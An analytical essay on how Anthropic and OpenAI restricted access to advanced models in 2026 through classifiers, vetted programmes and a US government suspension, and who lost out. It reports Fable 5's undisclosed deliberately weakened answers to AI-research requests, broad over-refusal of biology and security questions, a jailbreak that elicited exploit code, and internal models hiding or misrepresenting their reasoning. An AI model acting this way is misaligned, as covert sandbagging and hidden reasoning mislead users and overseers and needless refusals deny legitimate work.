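When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, including those about symptoms and laboratory results. The company retrained the classifiers in August, and in its tests they sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Patients, students and doctors gained the most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because the classifiers kept diverting questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

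These subjects are hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about the venom could come from a drug developer or a poisoner, and a classifier can't distinguish between them from the question alone.

When biologists outside Anthropic asked Fable questions about molecular biology or drug design, an Opus model answered. The best evidence of what they lost comes from Anthropic's own tests. In blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses, its scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80 percent of the time. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had helped its protein designers do parts of drug design about ten times faster.

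Anthropic had reasons to present Mythos favourably, and a hypothesis that scientists like may turn out to be false. But later laboratory results also favour Mythos. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins meant to attach to 12 targets in the body, and outside organisations tested them. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent in the field. If those rates held elsewhere, a laboratory that wanted ten working designs would need to make about 20 with Mythos and between 67 and 100 by ordinary methods. A biologist without Mythos would lose less than that comparison suggests, since they can still use Opus and specialised protein software.

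Working with the US government, Anthropic has since started a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted scientists access to Mythos with looser biology safeguards. The program had enrolled its first participants by early September but had not yet opened general enrolment.

### What security teams and software maintainers lose

At first, Fable 5 refused security workers much of the help it could have given them. Version 5.1 was less strict and could look for flaws in software, though not write exploits for them. Anthropic expected the new version's cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt users of the company's coding tool about 60 percent less often. Requests for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks its own system to see what would break, still went to an Opus model. So did requests to scan a program without its source code, which a small firm may need to do when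 it depends on software somebody else wrote.

Restricting Mythos also created work for people who did not have it. By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found in open-source projects as high or critical. Anthropic said reviewers had checked 1,752 of these, confirming the rating for 62 percent and finding that about one in ten was not a real flaw. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and maintainers outside the programme had to assess such reports without the model that produced them. Anthropic said in June that maintainers of critical open-source software would have priority when the programme next expanded, and some already belonged to it.

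Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restricting advanced AI creates "a massive imbalance", because policy binds defenders but not attackers. His argument assumes that attackers already have models nearly as good as the restricted ones. That assumption was doubtful when he spoke in June, but became more plausible after GLM-5.3 was released in August.

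### What researchers who study AI lose

Anthropic had also restricted help with AI research, at first without telling users when their requests were affected. The 319-page safety document for Fable 5 disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, such as building the systems used to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

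Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would hold back people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologised and agreed to tell users whenever the restriction applied.

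A hidden restriction does more damage than a refusal. Someone who gets a refusal can try another model, but a researcher who gets a bad answer without knowing why may abandon a good idea or publish a wrong result. Anthropic kept the restriction on AI development and later described the blocked tasks as a narrow set that includes chip design and the infrastructure for training a model across many machines.

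*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that outside researchers could not independently evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. They could test Fable 5, but the testing company Vals AI found that it refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that counted the weaker model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Neither set measures what the underlying model can do in the fields that led Anthropic to restrict it. The public has to rely for that information on Anthropic and on testers with special access, such as the British and American government institutes.

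Academics can't easily build a comparable model to study instead. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most computing power for their time, academic laboratories built about 65 percent in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Besiroglu and colleagues expected this shift to reduce outside scrutiny of influential models, and recommended structured access for researchers as one remedy. Vetting can therefore help academics if a company creates a category for people who want to test its claims.

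### Disabled people and access through institutions

The known cases of disabled people using restricted voice and face tools are mostly successes, such as the young patient in OpenAI's 2024 voice trial and the blind users of Microsoft's Seeing AI. But the patient got her voice back through doctors whose health system OpenAI had chosen as a partner. Someone with the same condition at another hospital could not have signed up on their own. These cases don't show how many people needed such tools and went without.

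A blind person can use an app like Seeing AI without passing a check meant for companies, but gets only the functions Microsoft decided to include.

### The government's order of June 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic mostly decided for itself who could use its models. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials had not finished the details when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later.

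On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under US export controls to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied even to those inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Their information came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

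Officials had been worried since April, when Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview's hacking ability. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". If the government believed that, it had reason to act quickly on evidence that the public version's safeguards could fail.

Anthropic replied that the evidence showed no such danger. The flaws were minor and already known, and less capable models could find them too. In later tests, every model it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a product, no company could release an advanced model. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process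 set out in law.

Security experts were harsher, and on 14 June Alex Stamos sent the government an open letter, signed by nearly 150 security leaders, asking it to lift the order. He told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). He worried that companies would stop building tools for defenders if a demonstration of ordinary defensive work could get a model banned. He had found no risks in Fable that other public models didn't also have, and he thought the order would help China.

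Nationality was a crude way to separate safe users from dangerous ones. The order would have stopped a German engineer from using Fable to protect an American hospital, but it would have let an American criminal use it. It makes more sense as a measure against foreign governments, although their agents could have evaded it by using an American's account.

### Mythos returns before Fable

On Friday 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had given more safeguards for public use, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first is reasonable if officials trusted a short list of known organisations more than they trusted a classifier. Wingrove and Metz reported that it was unclear what Anthropic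 had had to do to satisfy the officials.

The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, but gave access only to a small group of partners. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI did not name them and described the arrangement more mildly, as a limited preview at the government's request, with partners whose participation it had "shared with the government".

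OpenAI accepted the limit because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI had judged that Sol did not reach the company's critical threshold for cyber risk, though it conceded that tests can't cover every way people might combine a model with other tools.

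Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest models. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. Smaller firms could have made a similar complaint about Project Glasswing. A government has a better claim than a company to decide questions of national security, but outsiders can't check its choices any more easily if it doesn't publish its criteria.

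Unpublished criteria also make it hard to rule out favouritism. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department for months over limits on military use of its models, and in March the department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic received an order in June, while OpenAI received a request. The difference could reflect that dispute, or simply the fact that Anthropic's models were already on sale and OpenAI's was not.

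The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Part of the burden of the settlement therefore fell on ordinary programmers, who had no part in the negotiations, even though the blocked technique, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new.

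Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards before release. The company was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 for the broader group of Glasswing partners, including those abroad. OpenAI began releasing Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

### What equal prices say about motive

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 carried the same price, which counts against the simplest version of some critics' view that Anthropic was using safety as an excuse to protect its business. In the economists' model of damaged goods, a company holds back features to make richer customers pay more, so it has to charge more for the full version.

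The equal price of Mythos and Fable is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had little to gain from charging more for Mythos. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos in June, while Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* noted that both cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable was not a cheap version for people who couldn't afford Mythos. Anthropic charges more for better models, but it added nothing to the price of Mythos for its looser safeguards.

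A model's price also doesn't show whether a company restricts it to hold back competitors. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the hidden limits on AI research strengthened the argument that safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Such a restriction could protect Anthropic's lead even if the model were free.

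Project Glasswing's members included Microsoft and Google, which sells rival models. If Anthropic had wanted to use membership mainly against its competitors, it would be unlikely to have given Google its strongest hacking model. Its limits on AI development are more suspicious, because they cover the work that competitors do. Anthropic's defence was that these limits avoided helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

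The price doesn't rule out publicity as a motive either. Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before it released Fable 5, and a reputation for having a uniquely powerful model could have attracted investors. But the model's safeguards annoyed paying customers, and Anthropic said that keeping their data for 30 days had "real costs" for its business.

### Selling no version at all

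By November some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought that even vetted access was too risky for the newest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies and reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, but neither company denied in its reply that the debate was taking place.

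If a company keeps a model internal, customers can't jailbreak it, and rivals can't collect its answers to train their own models. The company also doesn't have to decide which hospital or bank deserves access, because no outsider gets any.

But misuse by customers is only one danger. Some employees feared that they could no longer control the models. Mills reported that the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it during internal tests. Unreleased models were also behind the July break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

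An internal-only policy would also make access more unequal. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis using an unreleased version of Claude that mathematicians elsewhere didn't have. If the same happened in medicine or AI research, only the companies' own staff could use the best tools, which is what Howard objected to in June.

Outsiders would also have less chance to check the company's decisions. Anthropic's promise to let government experts test powerful models covers tests before a broad release, and a model that stays internal has no such release. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so cost it money.

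Some people think companies could compromise by keeping their strongest models to themselves and selling products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Anthropic already does something similar with Claude Security. Outsiders would get some of the benefit, but only for problems that a company had chosen to build a product for. A biologist with an unusual question might still have to use a weaker model.
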